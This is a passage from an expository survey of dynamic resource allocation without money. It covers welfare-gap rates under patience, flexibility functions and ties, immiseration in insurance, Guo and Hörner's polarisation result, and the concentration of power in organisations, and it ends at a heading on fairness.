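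For three or more agents, Balseiro and colleagues proved only that the gap is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/(n+4)), because their recursion for small promises needs extra room below the frontier. With three agents the exponent is 1/7, so halving this bound requires 1 − γ to fall by a factor of 2⁷ = 128, and with ten agents the factor is 2¹⁴ = 16,384. They suspected that a tighter analysis could improve the rate.

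Blanchard and Jaillet raise the exponent on 1 − γ to 1 for any number of agents, so halving 1 − γ halves the guaranteed loss. They also weaken the assumptions of Balseiro and colleagues, who required the density to stay above some positive level and never exceed some upper limit. The first condition is enough for the upper bound, and the second is enough for the lower bound.

The number of agents still affects the constant. When the ball is small and close to the first-best point, Blanchard and Jaillet's margin formula multiplies (1 − γ)/r by about 256 for two agents with uniform utilities and by nearly 2,000 for ten.

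### When everyone knows the last round

Some allocation problems end on a known date, such as the close of a grant or the retirement of a telescope. If there are T rounds and no discounting, welfare is the average across rounds. The current round then has a weight of 1/T, compared with 1 − γ under discounting. A horizon of T rounds therefore resembles a discount factor of 1 − 1/T, so 100 rounds correspond to γ = 0.99.

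The two problems differ because agents become less patient as a deadline approaches, since they have less future utility to lose. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that a planner with endless rounds and γ = 1 − 1/T can keep every promise that a planner with T rounds can keep. All the lower bounds above therefore also hold for T rounds, with 1/T in place of 1 − γ.

A known last round adds to the loss. With no future allocations left to promise, the planner faces the one-round problem again and can learn almost nothing from the reports. In the running example, the last round yields at most 1/2 instead of 2/3, so the average loss over T rounds is at least 1/(6T). Except when one round is enough, the gap with a known last round is at least of order 1/T, even for utilities that allow a much smaller gap when the rounds never end.

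To reach nearly the same rates as before, Blanchard and Jaillet change the ball as the deadline approaches. For most rounds, the planner uses a ball close to the frontier, with a margin inversely proportional to the number of rounds left. Near the end, the margin becomes as wide as the ball, and the planner switches to larger balls farther from the frontier. With one round left, the ball lies inside the no-information set, where the planner can keep any promise with a lottery.

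This schedule loses at most as much as the endless version with 1 − γ = (ln T)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. For corners without ties, the factor ln T disappears and the gap is exactly of order 1/√T. For smooth frontiers the factor remains, so with two agents and uniform utilities the gap is between order 1/T and order (ln T)/T. For 100 rounds, these are 0.01 and 0.046, ignoring constants.

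Blanchard and Jaillet conjecture that (ln T)/T is the correct rate. The August 2026 version of their paper still lists the question as open, and there seems to be no later answer.

The random-walk estimate favours the conjecture. With t rounds left, the reports move agent 1's promise by about (v₂² − v₁²)/(2t), because the planner can spread the penalty over t rounds. This step causes a loss of 1.5 times its average square in each of those rounds, for a total of 1/(15t). Summing over all rounds gives about (ln T)/15, or an average loss of about (ln T)/(15T) per round. With discounting, the agents always have the same amount of future ahead of them, so there are no final rounds to produce the logarithm. As before, the estimate assumes that the edge of the achievable set bends like the frontier, which is least certain when few rounds remain.

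### The rates and the actual sizes

The table lists the rates and their values at γ = 0.99 or T = 100. These values omit constants, so they show how the cases compare as patience grows but don't estimate the welfare lost.

| Case | Order of the gap | Value at γ = 0.99 or T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded utilities, any number of agents | at most √(1 − γ) | 0.1 |
| Corner at the first-best point, no ties | √(1 − γ) | 0.1 |
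| Frontier between a corner and a smooth curve (a = 3/2) | (1 − γ)^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Smooth frontier, any number of agents | 1 − γ | 0.01 |
| Smooth frontier, three agents, earlier guarantee of Balseiro and colleagues | at most (1 − γ)^(1/7) | 0.52 |
| Corner, known last round | 1/√T | 0.1 |
| Two agents with uniform utilities, known last round | between 1/T and (ln T)/T | 0.01 to 0.046 |

The constants can matter more than the rates. At γ = 0.999, the example with a corner has a guaranteed loss of about 0.002, while √(1 − γ) is 0.032. The loss is small because the corner is blunt and the penalties are mild.

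The constants in the general proofs err in the other direction, requiring more patience than seems necessary. In the running example, a margin of 0.02 reduces welfare by about 4% of its first-best level. Blanchard and Jaillet's formula guarantees that this margin is enough only if γ is at least 0.99999. With weekly rounds, an agent that patient would give a benefit 20 years away about 99% of the weight of one today. The direct check suggests that, at the first-best point, the same margin is enough when γ = 0.99.

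The simulations of Balseiro and colleagues show the same problem. At γ = 0.9969, their mechanism delivers a total of 0.533, capturing only a fifth of the gain that reports could provide over a coin toss. At γ = 0.9985, it delivers 0.6 and captures three fifths. Halving 1 − γ halves the loss, as the theory predicts, but the loss is still 0.067. If the random-walk estimate is right, the unavoidable loss at γ = 0.9985 is only about 0.0001, and almost all of the 0.067 comes from the mechanism's safety margin.

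## Why are rewards and penalties cheap when agents' utilities are close?

The shape of the frontier determines how fast the welfare gap shrinks. That shape depends on how often the agents' utilities are nearly equal. If they often are, the frontier is smooth.

After an agent makes a high claim, the planner owes it less, so in some later round the planner has to withhold a resource that the agent would otherwise have won. Giving the resource to another agent is better than leaving it unused, which would waste all its value. Suppose the penalised agent's utility in that round is 0.90 and the other agent's is 0.88. The penalised agent loses 0.90, but total welfare falls by only 0.02. If the other agent's utility is 0.30, the penalty is just as large, but welfare falls by 0.60. Similarly, the planner can reward an agent by giving it a resource that someone else values slightly more, and welfare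 falls only by the difference.

When agents are patient, the planner can wait for close rounds to reward or penalize them. The weighted allocation rule does this automatically. If agent 1's weight is 5% higher than agent 2's, the only change is that agent 1 also wins the rounds it would otherwise have lost by less than 5%.

### Measuring how much utility can move

To measure how often such rounds occur, Blanchard and Jaillet define a flexibility function for each pair of agents:

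f(η; i, j) = E[ uᵢ × 1{uⱼ is the highest utility} × 1{uᵢ ≤ uⱼ ≤ (1 + η)uᵢ} ].

Each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The function f(η; i, j) is the average utility per round that agent i would gain if the planner gave it every resource that agent j wins by a factor of at most 1 + η. Agent j loses at most 1 + η times what agent i gains, so the transfer lowers welfare by at most η × f(η; i, j).

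In the running example, when agent 1's utility is u, agent 2's utility is between u and (1 + η)u with probability ηu, unless u is very close to 1. Averaging u × ηu over u gives about η/3, so flexibility grows roughly in proportion to η. The exact formula is f(η; 1, 2) = [1 − 1/(1 + η)²]/6.

| Agent 1 also wins if it loses by less than | Agent 1 gains | Agent 2 loses | Fall in welfare | Share of agent 2's loss that is wasted |
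|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.00002 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.0155 | 0.0159 | 0.0004 | 2.4% |
| 25% | 0.0600 | 0.0667 | 0.0067 | 10% |

Moving a small amount x from one agent to the other therefore requires η to be about 3x and causes a loss of about 1.5x². The loss grows with the square of x because a larger transfer uses more rounds, and the agents' utilities are further apart in the added rounds.

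In the example where the frontier has a corner, agent 1's utility was 1/4 or 3/4 and agent 2's was 1/2 or 1. In the closest round that agent 2 wins, agent 2's utility is 1 and agent 1's is 3/4, so f(η; 1, 2) is zero until η reaches 1/3. In the closest round that agent 1 wins, agent 1's utility is 3/4 and agent 2's is 1/2, so f(η; 2, 1) is zero until η reaches 1/2. The planner therefore has to give up a fixed share of even the smallest transfer.

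### Rates between a corner and a smooth curve

Flexibility can also grow more slowly than η without being zero. Suppose that for two agents both flexibility functions grow like η^p, where p is at least 1. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that the welfare gap is then of order

(1 − γ)^((1 + 1/p)/2).

To move an amount x of utility, the planner needs an η of about x^(1/p). The loss is η times the utility moved, or x^(1 + 1/p), which gives the earlier rate of (1 − γ)^(a/2) with a = 1 + 1/p. With p = 1 the gap is of order 1 − γ, and as p grows the rate approaches √(1 − γ).

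Blanchard and Jaillet's illustration uses the same two agents as their simulations, and they report p = 2 and a gap of order (1 − γ)^(3/4). The two utilities are close only when both are near 1/2, which is rare for agent 2. However, the density they give for agent 2, 3(1 − 2x)², falls too quickly near 1/2 to produce p = 2. A direct calculation gives f(η; 1, 2) = η³/8, so p is 3 and the gap is of order (1 − γ)^(2/3). A density of 2|1 − 2x| would give f(η; 1, 2) = η²/8, which matches the reported p = 2 and exponent of 3/4.

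The next table uses that corrected density to compare the welfare cost of moving utility to agent 1.

| Utilities | Cost of moving 0.01 | Cost of moving 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or 3/4 against 1/2 or 1 (corner) | 0.0033 | 0.00033 |
| 1/2 or 3/2 against a density of 2\|1 − 2x\| (p = 2) | 0.0019 | 0.00006 |
| Both uniform on [0,1] (p = 1) | 0.00015 | 0.0000015 |

The cases differ more when transfers are smaller, so the rates matter most when agents are very patient and promises change only a little.

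### When agents tie exactly

If agents sometimes have the same utility, the planner can move utility between them without reducing total welfare. For example, if two agents' utilities are independently 1/3, 2/3 or 1 with equal probability, they tie in a third of all rounds. First-best welfare is 22/27, or 0.815, regardless of who wins the ties. If agent 2 wins all of them, agent 1 gets 0.296 and agent 2 gets 0.519. If agent 1 wins them all, these utilities swap. By changing the odds in a tie, the planner can deliver every split in between, so the frontier has a straight segment on which every point is first-best. Flexibility is 2/9 even when η is zero.

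Suppose the planner starts in the middle of this segment, with a promise of 0.407 to each agent. Reports move the promises along the segment. If agent 1's promise falls to 0.38, the planner lets that agent win 38% of ties instead of half, and welfare does not change. Welfare falls only if the promises reach an end of the segment.

The promises take a long time to reach an end of their range. With γ = 0.99 and the smallest penalties that keep the agents truthful, the promises move by at most 0.0034 per round. Reaching an end would take 33 consecutive rounds in which the same agent reports 1 and the other reports 1/3. If we treat the promises as a random walk, they reach an end after about 3,150 rounds on average, and the rounds after that have an average discounted weight of about 0.0007. At γ = 0.999, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The estimate has the form 2e^(−0.8/√(1 − γ)), so it falls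 faster than any power of 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

Blanchard and Jaillet's general result assumes that each agent whose utility the planner needs to know has a positive probability of tying with another agent for the highest utility. The gap is then at most of order (1 − γ)e^(−c/√(1 − γ)), where c depends on the utilities.

The ball mechanism alone cannot prove this. The ball has to fit inside the full-information set, so its radius is limited and its margin cannot be smaller than order 1 − γ. The authors get around this by gluing arcs of larger circles onto smaller balls:

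1. The planner places balls that nearly touch the flat segment towards each of its ends. The earlier result guarantees that it can keep the promises inside them.
2. Between these balls it draws an arc of a much larger circle. Most of that circle lies outside the full-information set, but a promise that drifts off the end of the arc lands in one of the balls, so the planner never has to use the rest of the circle.
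3. The arc needs a smaller margin than the balls, so its middle lies closer to the frontier than they do. The planner can then use the new region to support a flatter arc, and so on.

The full proof replaces the stack of arcs with a single curve. Let m(y) be the margin at distance y from the middle of the flat segment. As in the margin rule, the inward pull must outweigh the sideways steps. The pull is about (1 − γ)m(y), and the steps can carry a promise past the curve by an amount proportional to m″(y)(1 − γ)², where m″ is the second derivative of m. The two balance when m″(y) is a fixed multiple of m(y)/(1 − γ). The hyperbolic cosine cosh(cy/√(1 − γ)), with c constant, has this property. It grows almost exponentially away from the middle, so a margin of order 1 − γ at the ends becomes exponentially small in the middle, where the planner starts.

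The smaller gap requires every agent to have ties. If a third agent with a utility of 1/2 or 0.9 joins the other two, it never ties with either of them, and the gap goes back to order √(1 − γ). The smaller gap is also impossible when the last round is known.

Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near-ties are almost as useful. Suppose agent 2's three utilities are each 1% higher, so that its utility is slightly higher in every former tie. The gap is now formally of order √(1 − γ), but the planner can still split these rounds evenly, as if they were ties. This lowers total utility by about 0.0011 per round, a small loss when γ is 0.99, and leaves the planner nearly as much room for rewards and penalties as before.

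### A graph test for several agents

With more than two agents, the planner does not need every pair to have close rounds. Blanchard and Jaillet draw a graph with an arrow from agent i to agent j if f(η; i, j) grows at least in proportion to η when η is small. An arrow means the planner can discipline agent j with little loss of total utility by giving agent i some of the resources that agent j narrowly wins. This moves utility from j to i, against the direction of the arrow.

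A group of agents is strongly connected if one can follow arrows from any member to any other without leaving the group. The gap is at most of order 1 − γ if the agents can be split into strongly connected groups of at least two. Each group needs a second agent because the planner would otherwise have nobody to give a lone agent's resources to. The test leaves out agents whose exact utilities the planner never needs, such as an agent whose utility is always matched or beaten by somebody else's.

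Suppose two agents have utilities uniform on [0,1], and two others have utilities that are zero half the time and otherwise uniform between 2 and 3. No agent in one pair ever comes close to an agent in the other, but the agents within each pair are strongly connected. The planner can therefore settle each pair's rewards and penalties within the pair.

In the example that the authors draw, the agents have these utilities:

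| Agent | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 with probability 3/4, otherwise uniform on [0, 1/4] |
| 2 | 1/5 with probability 5/6, otherwise uniform on [1/2, 2/3] |
| 3 | 1/8 or 1/2 with probability 3/8 each, otherwise uniform on [3/4, 1] |

Working through the possible close rounds gives four arrows.

| Arrow | Where the close rounds come from | Flexibility for small η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Agent 2 is at 1/5 and agent 1 just below it | η/80 |
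| 2 → 1 | Agent 1 is just above 1/5 and agent 2 at 1/5 | η/80 |
| 1 → 3 | Agent 3 is just above 3/4 and agent 1 at 3/4 | 27η/64 |
| 3 → 2 | Agent 2 is just above 1/2 and agent 3 at 1/2 | 3η/128 |

There is no arrow from 3 to 1, because whenever agent 1 has the highest utility, agent 3's utility is at least a third lower. But the arrows 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 form a loop, so the three agents are strongly connected and the gap is at most of order 1 − γ.

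The loop lets the planner reward agent 3 at agent 1's expense through agent 2. The planner gives agent 3 some resources that agent 2 narrowly wins, and compensates agent 2 with resources that agent 1 narrowly wins. Moving 0.001 per round this way lowers total utility by about 0.00006. Giving agent 3 resources that agent 1 wins outright would lower it by at least 0.0005.

The test can fail even if every agent has an arrow in and an arrow out. Blanchard and Jaillet give the example of a five-agent chain, 1 ⇄ 2 → 3 → 4 ⇄ 5. The planner can penalise agent 3 with little loss of welfare by giving resources to agent 2, and reward it with little loss by taking them from agent 4. But each time the planner does both, utility moves from agents 4 and 5 to agents 1 and 2, and moving it back would cause a larger loss. The test fails because agent 3 does not belong to any strongly connected group.

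A simpler condition covers many common distributions. The gap is at most of order 1 − γ if each relevant agent shares a range of utilities with another agent, and both have a density above some positive level throughout that range. The same bound holds if both have one particular positive utility with positive probability. In either case, the shared utilities must be high enough to win sometimes. If two food banks often value a load at between 0.2 and 0.4 but a third always values it at 0.5 or more, the overlap between the first two gives the planner no flexibility.

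### Where the bounds do not meet

For general utilities, Blanchard and Jaillet treat the flexibility functions as the capacities of pipes between agents. For each pair of agents in a group, they find the largest flow from one to the other through pipes inside the group. The smallest of these flows limits how well the planner can discipline the whole group and gives an upper bound on the welfare gap. For the lower bound, they add up each agent's flexibility with everyone else, in both directions, and use the smallest total.

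Both bounds, like the two-agent formula, multiply √(1 − γ) by the η at which flexibility is about √(1 − γ). They agree if the two measures of flexibility grow at the same rate. They also imply that the gap shrinks more slowly than 1 − γ if one agent has no arrows in or out.

In the five-agent chain, however, every agent has a link to some other agent that transfers utility with little loss, so the lower bound is of order 1 − γ. No grouping of the agents lets utility move in all directions with little loss, so if the missing links carry nothing for small η, the upper bound stays at order √(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the lower and upper bounds are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The lower bound compares one agent with the best of all the others, so it does not reflect a bottleneck between groups.

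The same disagreement can arise with two agents if the planner can penalize only one of them with little loss of total utility. Let agent 1's utility be 1/2 or 3/2, and let agent 2's be uniform on [0, 1/4] half the time and on [1/2, 1] the other half. Agent 2's utility is often only slightly higher than agent 1's, but whenever agent 1's is higher, it is at least 1.5 times agent 2's. The planner therefore loses little by taking an allocation from agent 2, but loses much more by taking one from agent 1.

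The true gap may be closer to the lower bound here. The planner could favour agent 1 slightly from the start, since shifting utility in that direction loses little efficiency, and then reward agent 2 by favouring agent 1 less. By the random-walk reasoning, the gap would then be close to order 1 − γ, up to logarithmic factors, but the proven bounds don't settle this.

### Choosing where to allocate without money

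These results can help a planner decide which resources to allocate without money, and Blanchard and Jaillet add that the results could inform decisions that affect agents' utilities. Allocation without money works best when agents often want the resource about equally, as might be true of several laboratories with similar programmes sharing an instrument. If one laboratory's need is always far above or far below the others', the planner cannot reward or penalise it without losing much total utility.

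But when utilities are close, there is also less to gain from asking for reports. If two agents always tie, a coin toss is already first-best. The most promising cases have frequent near-ties but also rounds in which one agent values the resource much more, as with the two agents whose utilities are 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Reports can raise their welfare by up to 0.148 per round over a coin toss, and at γ = 0.99 the planner can capture nearly all of that gain.

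A planner cannot get the benefit of ties just by asking coarser questions. If the two agents in the running example could report only low, medium or high, the planner would often choose at random between agents whose utilities differed. The loss would be 0.0185 per round, compared with an estimated 0.0007 with full reports at γ = 0.99. Changing the resource might help more. Food banks' utilities for a mixed truckload are probably closer together than for a truckload of potatoes, but the planner would gain less from sending each mixed load to the food bank that values it most.

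## What happens to agents in the long run?

A rule can have a small welfare gap and still leave agents with very little in the far future. In simulations by Balseiro and colleagues, for example, both agents' promises drifted down. Economists first studied this kind of drift in insurance, where a claim today also lowers what the insured person is promised later.

### Promises that fall without limit

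In the insurance problem of Thomas and Worrall, a person wants steady consumption but has a fluctuating income that only they can see. The insurer pays out when the person reports a low income, which tempts them to report a low income when it is high. To remove the temptation, the insurer lowers the person's promised utility after each payout.

*Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment* (Myerson, 2025) works through a simplified version in which income is 0 or 2 with equal probability in each round and γ is 0.9. The person dislikes risk enough to accept a steady 0.76 in place of this income, which averages 1. An insurer who could see the income would provide a steady 1.

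The best truthful contract comes close to full insurance. After a report of 0, the insurer pays out 0.965 and reduces the person's wealth in the next round by 0.672. After a report of 2, it collects 0.945 and adds 0.650 to the person's wealth. Each unit of wealth yields 0.1 of income per round, so a report of 0 lowers the person's consumption by about 0.067 in every later round. At the outset, the contract is worth as much as a steady income of 0.99, but with probability 1 the person's wealth eventually falls without limit.

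The argument runs as follows:

1. Consider what it costs the insurer to raise the person's utility by a small amount. This marginal cost is low for a poor person, who gains a lot of utility from a little money, and high for a rich one.
2. The insurer can raise the person's utility today. Alternatively, it can raise every possible promise for the next round by the same amount of utility, which leaves the differences between promises, and so the incentives, unchanged. In the best contract neither way is cheaper, so today's marginal cost equals the average marginal cost in the next round.
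3. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. A martingale that cannot fall below zero settles down eventually, with probability 1.
4. The marginal cost cannot settle at a positive level, because the insurer has to keep changing the person's wealth in response to reports. It therefore settles at zero, which happens only as the person becomes poorer without limit.

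In Myerson's example, the marginal cost falls by 3.3% after a report of 0 and rises by 3.3% after a report of 2, so one fall and one rise together leave it about 0.1% lower. Its average over all possible histories stays constant only because a few lucky people become extremely rich while nearly everyone else becomes poorer.

The drift is slow, though. The person loses 0.011 of wealth per round on average, while a single report moves wealth up or down by about 0.66. Luck outweighs the drift for roughly the first 3,600 rounds, so someone who is poor after 100 rounds has mostly had bad luck.

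Atkeson and Lucas (1992), in *On Efficient Distribution With Private Information*, studied a population whose members have private, changing needs. In the examples they solved, inequality keeps growing under the efficient allocation, with a shrinking fraction of people receiving a growing share of the resources. Economists call this outcome immiseration.

### When the drift stops

The main reply in later work is that immiseration requires people to commit permanently to the contract. If the insured person can leave, the insurer has to keep promising more than the person could get elsewhere. Christopher Phelan showed in 1995 that consumption then converges to a stable distribution across people. Phelan (2006) studied a version with successive generations and hidden effort, in which efficient incentives produce inequality but also mobility, so families can rise as well as fall.

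Myerson shows that access to other lenders can reverse the downward drift in wealth. If people can borrow and save with many competing bankers, a person with an income of 2 could claim an income of 0, collect the payout and save it elsewhere. Bankers therefore can't afford to subsidise people who report low incomes and can only lend to them. In the example, a person with an income of 0 borrows 0.878, and their wealth falls by 0.975 in the next round. A person with an income of 2 saves 0.922, and their wealth rises by 1.025. Wealth now rises by 0.025 per round on average and grows without limit with probability 1. People save more than they borrow because they want a cushion against bad rounds.

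Long-run outcomes also depend on the shape of the utility function. *Efficient dynamic allocations in endowment economies with linear utilities and private information* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2020) revisits the problem of Atkeson and Lucas for people whose utility rises in proportion to consumption. In that case, efficient allocations with immiseration always exist, but there may also be efficient allocations without it. Utility is also linear in the allocation model, where it is proportional to an agent's chance of winning. Promises in that model cannot be negative, so they cannot fall without limit as they can in the insurance problem.

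### A good the agent always wants

Guo and Hörner solved such a problem exactly for one agent, in a version of their two-round example with infinitely many rounds. The agent always wants the good, but its utility exceeds the cost of supply only in some rounds. The planner's payoff is the agent's utility minus that cost.

The optimal mechanism gives the agent an entitlement, the number of units it may claim in a row with no questions asked. Each round, the entitlement first drops by one, and the agent can then take today's unit. If the agent declines, the planner adds just enough units to the end of its entitlement to make a low-utility agent equally well off taking or declining today's unit. A high-utility agent prefers to take it.

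Take the numbers from the two-round example (a good worth 3 or 1 with equal probability, at a cost of 9/4), with γ at 0.9. An agent with an entitlement of 10 that declines a unit gives up a utility of 1 today. The eleventh unit in line, ten rounds away, is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to it now, so the planner has to add that unit and about half of the next one. (Half a unit means a one-in-two chance of receiving it.)

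| Entitlement now | After claiming | After declining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.85 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.48 |
| 20 | 19 | 24.03 |

A small entitlement shrinks even when the agent declines the good. When the entitlement is larger, the units added as compensation for declining come so far in the future that the planner must add many of them. Above an entitlement of about 28, no finite number is enough, and an agent that declines receives the good in every later round.

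The entitlement is another way to write the promised utility. An agent with a low utility does equally well whether or not it claims, so every agent can expect what it would get by claiming one unit after another until the entitlement ran out. An entitlement of 10 therefore corresponds to a promise of 2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 1.30 per round.

### Always or never

In the long run, the agent's entitlement either falls to zero, after which the planner never supplies the good again, or becomes infinite, after which the planner always supplies it. Guo and Hörner call this polarisation.

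The planner puts off inefficient allocations for as long as it can. It does best to fulfil a promise by supplying the good when the agent's utility is high. Supplying the good at a utility of 3 gains the planner 0.75, or 0.25 per unit of utility delivered, while supplying it at a utility of 1 loses the planner 1.25 per unit. So as long as the promise allows, the planner supplies the good exactly when the utility is high. But the promise changes with the agent's reports, and eventually it becomes either so small that the planner cannot supply the good even when the utility is high, or so large that the planner has to supply it in every round.

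The chance of each ending follows from the fact that the planner's marginal gain, which is how much its payoff would rise if it owed the agent slightly more, is a martingale. This gain is 0.25 for an agent close to being cut off, because the planner can deliver the additional utility in a round when the agent's utility is 3, and −1.25 for an agent close to permanent supply. The planner chooses the starting promise that maximises its payoff, so the marginal gain starts at zero and its average must stay at zero. The agent therefore ends with nothing with probability 5/6 and with permanent supply with probability 1/6.

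These odds do not depend on the discount factor, or on how often the agent's utility is high. More patience only delays the ending.

In the insurance problem, immiseration is the only possible long-run outcome because the marginal cost of adding to a person's utility rises without limit as they get richer. That cost is a martingale that cannot fall below zero, and such a process has zero probability of rising without limit. In Guo and Hörner's problem, the marginal gain is bounded above and below, so an agent can end up at either extreme.

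In the example, the agent starts with an entitlement of about 11 units. It eventually receives the good forever if the rounds it declines make up more than about 61% of the discounted total, in which early rounds count for more. Otherwise the planner eventually cuts it off. If the agent claims the good in each of the first five rounds, it is certain to be cut off eventually, although it can still claim the units it has left. A normal approximation suggests that the outcome is already certain after 30 rounds in about nine cases out of ten.

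The planner's payoff averages about 0.33 per round, compared with 0.375 if it could see the agent's utility and zero if it made no promises. The payoff falls over time, from 0.375 per round in the early phase to 0 if the agent has lost the good, or −0.25 if the agent receives it every time.

### Why payments reverse the pattern

If the planner could charge for each unit, supply would stay efficient forever, as in the two-round example. In 2005, Marco Battaglini studied a seller who wants revenue and faces the same kind of agent. In that model, efficiency improves over time. Once the buyer reports a high utility, supply is efficient from then on, and it approaches efficiency even if the buyer keeps reporting a low one.

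Buyers with a high utility may understate it to pay less. The seller therefore undersupplies buyers who report a low utility, to make understating less attractive. It has no reason to do this in the distant future. The buyer's current utility reveals little about what the good will be worth to it many rounds from now, so the seller can charge for those units in advance, before the buyer has any private information about them.

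Guo and Hörner conclude that money in such models both transfers value before private information arises and settles promises immediately. A planner without money has to settle its promises by misallocating the good later, and it does best to delay this as long as possible.

Even payments in one direction can be enough to make later rounds more efficient. Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Reward Design*, studies an employer who can pay a worker but cannot charge one. The worker's cost of working is private and changes every round. Suppose the cost is uniform between 0 and 1, and a round of work is worth 1.2 to the employer. With a single round, the employer does best by offering 0.6, and the worker works 60% of the time. With two rounds, the employer can hold back the 0.6 earned in round one and pay 1.1 at the end if the worker also works in round two. The worker then always works in round two, since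 the cost never exceeds 1, and the employer pays only 0.5 extra, which is the average cost. Over a longer period, postponed wages build up until every later round is efficient. Unlike Guo and Hörner's planner, the employer can pay what it owes without distorting anyone's work.

Guo and Hörner also work out when the planner would use money if it could pay the agent but not charge it, and counted each payment as a cost. In the example, paying an agent with a low utility to decline the good costs 1, while supplying the good wastefully costs 9/4 − 1 = 1.25, so the planner would use some money. If the good cost less than 2 to supply, the planner would use only promises.

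### Utilities that persist

So far, the agent's utility in one round has been independent of its utility in the next. Guo and Hörner use a two-round example to show how persistence changes the problem. Let κ be the probability that tomorrow's utility is the same as today's. An agent with a utility of 1 today expects a utility of κ × 1 + (1 − κ) × 3 = 3 − 2κ tomorrow.

A simple rule gives the agent a quota of one unit, to use in either round. An agent with a utility of 3 uses it today, and the planner gains 3/4. An agent with a utility of 1 saves it for tomorrow, and the planner's expected gain is 3 − 2κ − 9/4. Since both cases are equally likely, the planner's expected payoff is 3/4 − κ.

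The quota gives an agent more than it needs to be willing to wait. An agent with a utility of 1 is willing to wait if it receives tomorrow's unit with probability 1/(3 − 2κ), because that chance is worth exactly 1 to it. The optimal mechanism offers exactly this chance, and the planner's payoff becomes (6 − 7κ)/(12 − 8κ). A planner who could see the agent's utility would get 0.75 over the two rounds.

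| Persistence κ | Chance of tomorrow's unit after declining | Payoff with the quota | Payoff with the optimal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.172 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.05 (better to offer nothing) | 0.071 |

Persistence lowers both payoffs because an agent with low utility today will probably have low utility tomorrow. Tomorrow's unit is then less attractive to the agent, so the planner has to promise more of it. The planner is also more likely to supply the unit when it is worth less than it costs. The quota becomes useless once κ reaches 3/4, and the optimal mechanism becomes useless once κ reaches 6/7.

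With endless rounds, persistence also means that a single promised utility is no longer enough, as the food bank with the potatoes showed. The method of Fernandes and Phelan gives the agent a separate promise for each utility it might have in the next round, which here means one for high utility and one for low. This is enough because, once the agent knows its next utility, its current one doesn't help predict the rounds after that. An agent that lied today will therefore judge the plan tomorrow just as an honest agent with the same utility would.

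Not every pair of promises is possible. For example, the planner cannot promise permanent supply to an agent with a high utility and nothing to an agent with a low one, because both would claim the high utility. Guo and Hörner show that the limits of the possible pairs come from plans that ignore reports and either supply the good at once for a number of rounds and then stop, or wait for a number of rounds and then supply it forever. The optimal mechanism uses only pairs that match those from supplying at once and then stopping. The number of rounds identifies the pair, so the planner can again track a single number, the entitlement.

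Persistence also explains why the planner adds new units at the end of the entitlement. An agent with a low utility expects its utility to recover over time, so before discounting, it values a distant unit more than the next one. The planner also prefers the distant unit, because it is more likely to arrive when the agent's utility is high. In the example above, if the agent's utility stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.8, an agent with an entitlement of 1 that declines needs a 0.79 chance of tomorrow's unit, compared with 0.56 when utilities are independent. An agent with an entitlement of 10 needs almost the same compensation in both cases (1.49 additional units with persistence and 1.48 without).

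Larger compensation moves the entitlement faster towards one of its two endings, which shortens the efficient phase. In one of Guo and Hörner's numerical examples, the planner's payoff is about 0.24 when the agent's utility stays the same 90% of the time and about 0.40 when it is nearly independent across rounds, compared with 0.5 for a planner who could see the utility. If the utility never changed, promises would be useless, and the planner would have to choose at the start between always allocating and never allocating. Guo and Hörner (2015) note in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, an earlier version of the work, that the agent may nevertheless benefit from persistence.

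The efficiency loss arises because the agent's utility tends to stay the same from round to round, not because the agent knows something about its future. If the utility switched between high and low every round, the planner could let the agent choose between receiving the good in all the odd rounds and in all the even ones. A sufficiently patient agent would choose the rounds in which its utility is high, and the planner would reach the first-best.

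### Power in organisations and partnerships

Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power dynamics in organizations*, find a similar pattern inside firms. A principal has formal authority to choose projects, but only an agent with its own preferences knows which projects are available. The prospect of future power motivates the agent to use its power well today. According to Guo and Hörner, whose version with independent utilities is close to this model, the agent's power eventually becomes either restricted or entrenched.

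Entrenched power can therefore be a by-product of good incentives. Li and colleagues use this to explain why similar firms organise themselves differently, why differences in their performance persist, and why established firms miss new opportunities. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) illustrates the research with the Sears catalogue. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a great deal of money, and analysts had urged Sears for years to spend on its shops instead, but the company kept publishing it.

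Power can also become concentrated among people who start out equal. *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* (2026) models identical agents who contribute work they would rather avoid to a shared good and have no outside authority to enforce their agreements. Optimal self-governance puts a few of them permanently in charge, and these managers must receive more than the others to stay motivated.

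Carrasco, Fuchs and Fukuda (2019) prove a related result for joint decisions between two partners. A partner who reports an extreme preference gets more influence on the current decision and less on later ones. The weights on the two partners' interests therefore change from round to round, and on average they become more unequal. In the long run, the optimal rule follows only one partner's wishes.

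The long-run outcome depends on what the partners disagree about. In simulations of two partners who insure each other, one of them takes over permanently. If they choose a common policy, such as an interest rate, control can pass from one to the other. When one partner has nearly all the weight, the decision is already very close to that partner's favourite, so moving it slightly towards the other barely hurts the dominant partner. The rule therefore changes the weights by smaller and smaller amounts, and one partner stays in charge for a long time. But a long run of unfavourable reports can eventually shift control to the other.

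Carrasco and Fuchs point out in an early draft that complete dictatorship is stable, unlike immiseration. A dictator has no reason to misreport, and the other partner's reports have no effect, so the promises stop changing. Under immiseration, an insured person's promised utility keeps falling.

In the simulations, inequality grows faster when the agents are less patient, because their promises move further in each round. In the running example with uniform utilities and two agents sharing a resource, a random-walk estimate of the time reports would take to push one agent's promise from 1/3 to zero is about 25,000 rounds when γ is 0.99 and about 250 when γ is 0.9. In both cases the agents give practically no weight to the rounds after that. Guo and Hörner's single agent reaches its final state much sooner because the planner does not adjust the allocation as the promise drifts, so any deviation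 from the promise's starting level grows.

### Are these outcomes fair to honest agents?

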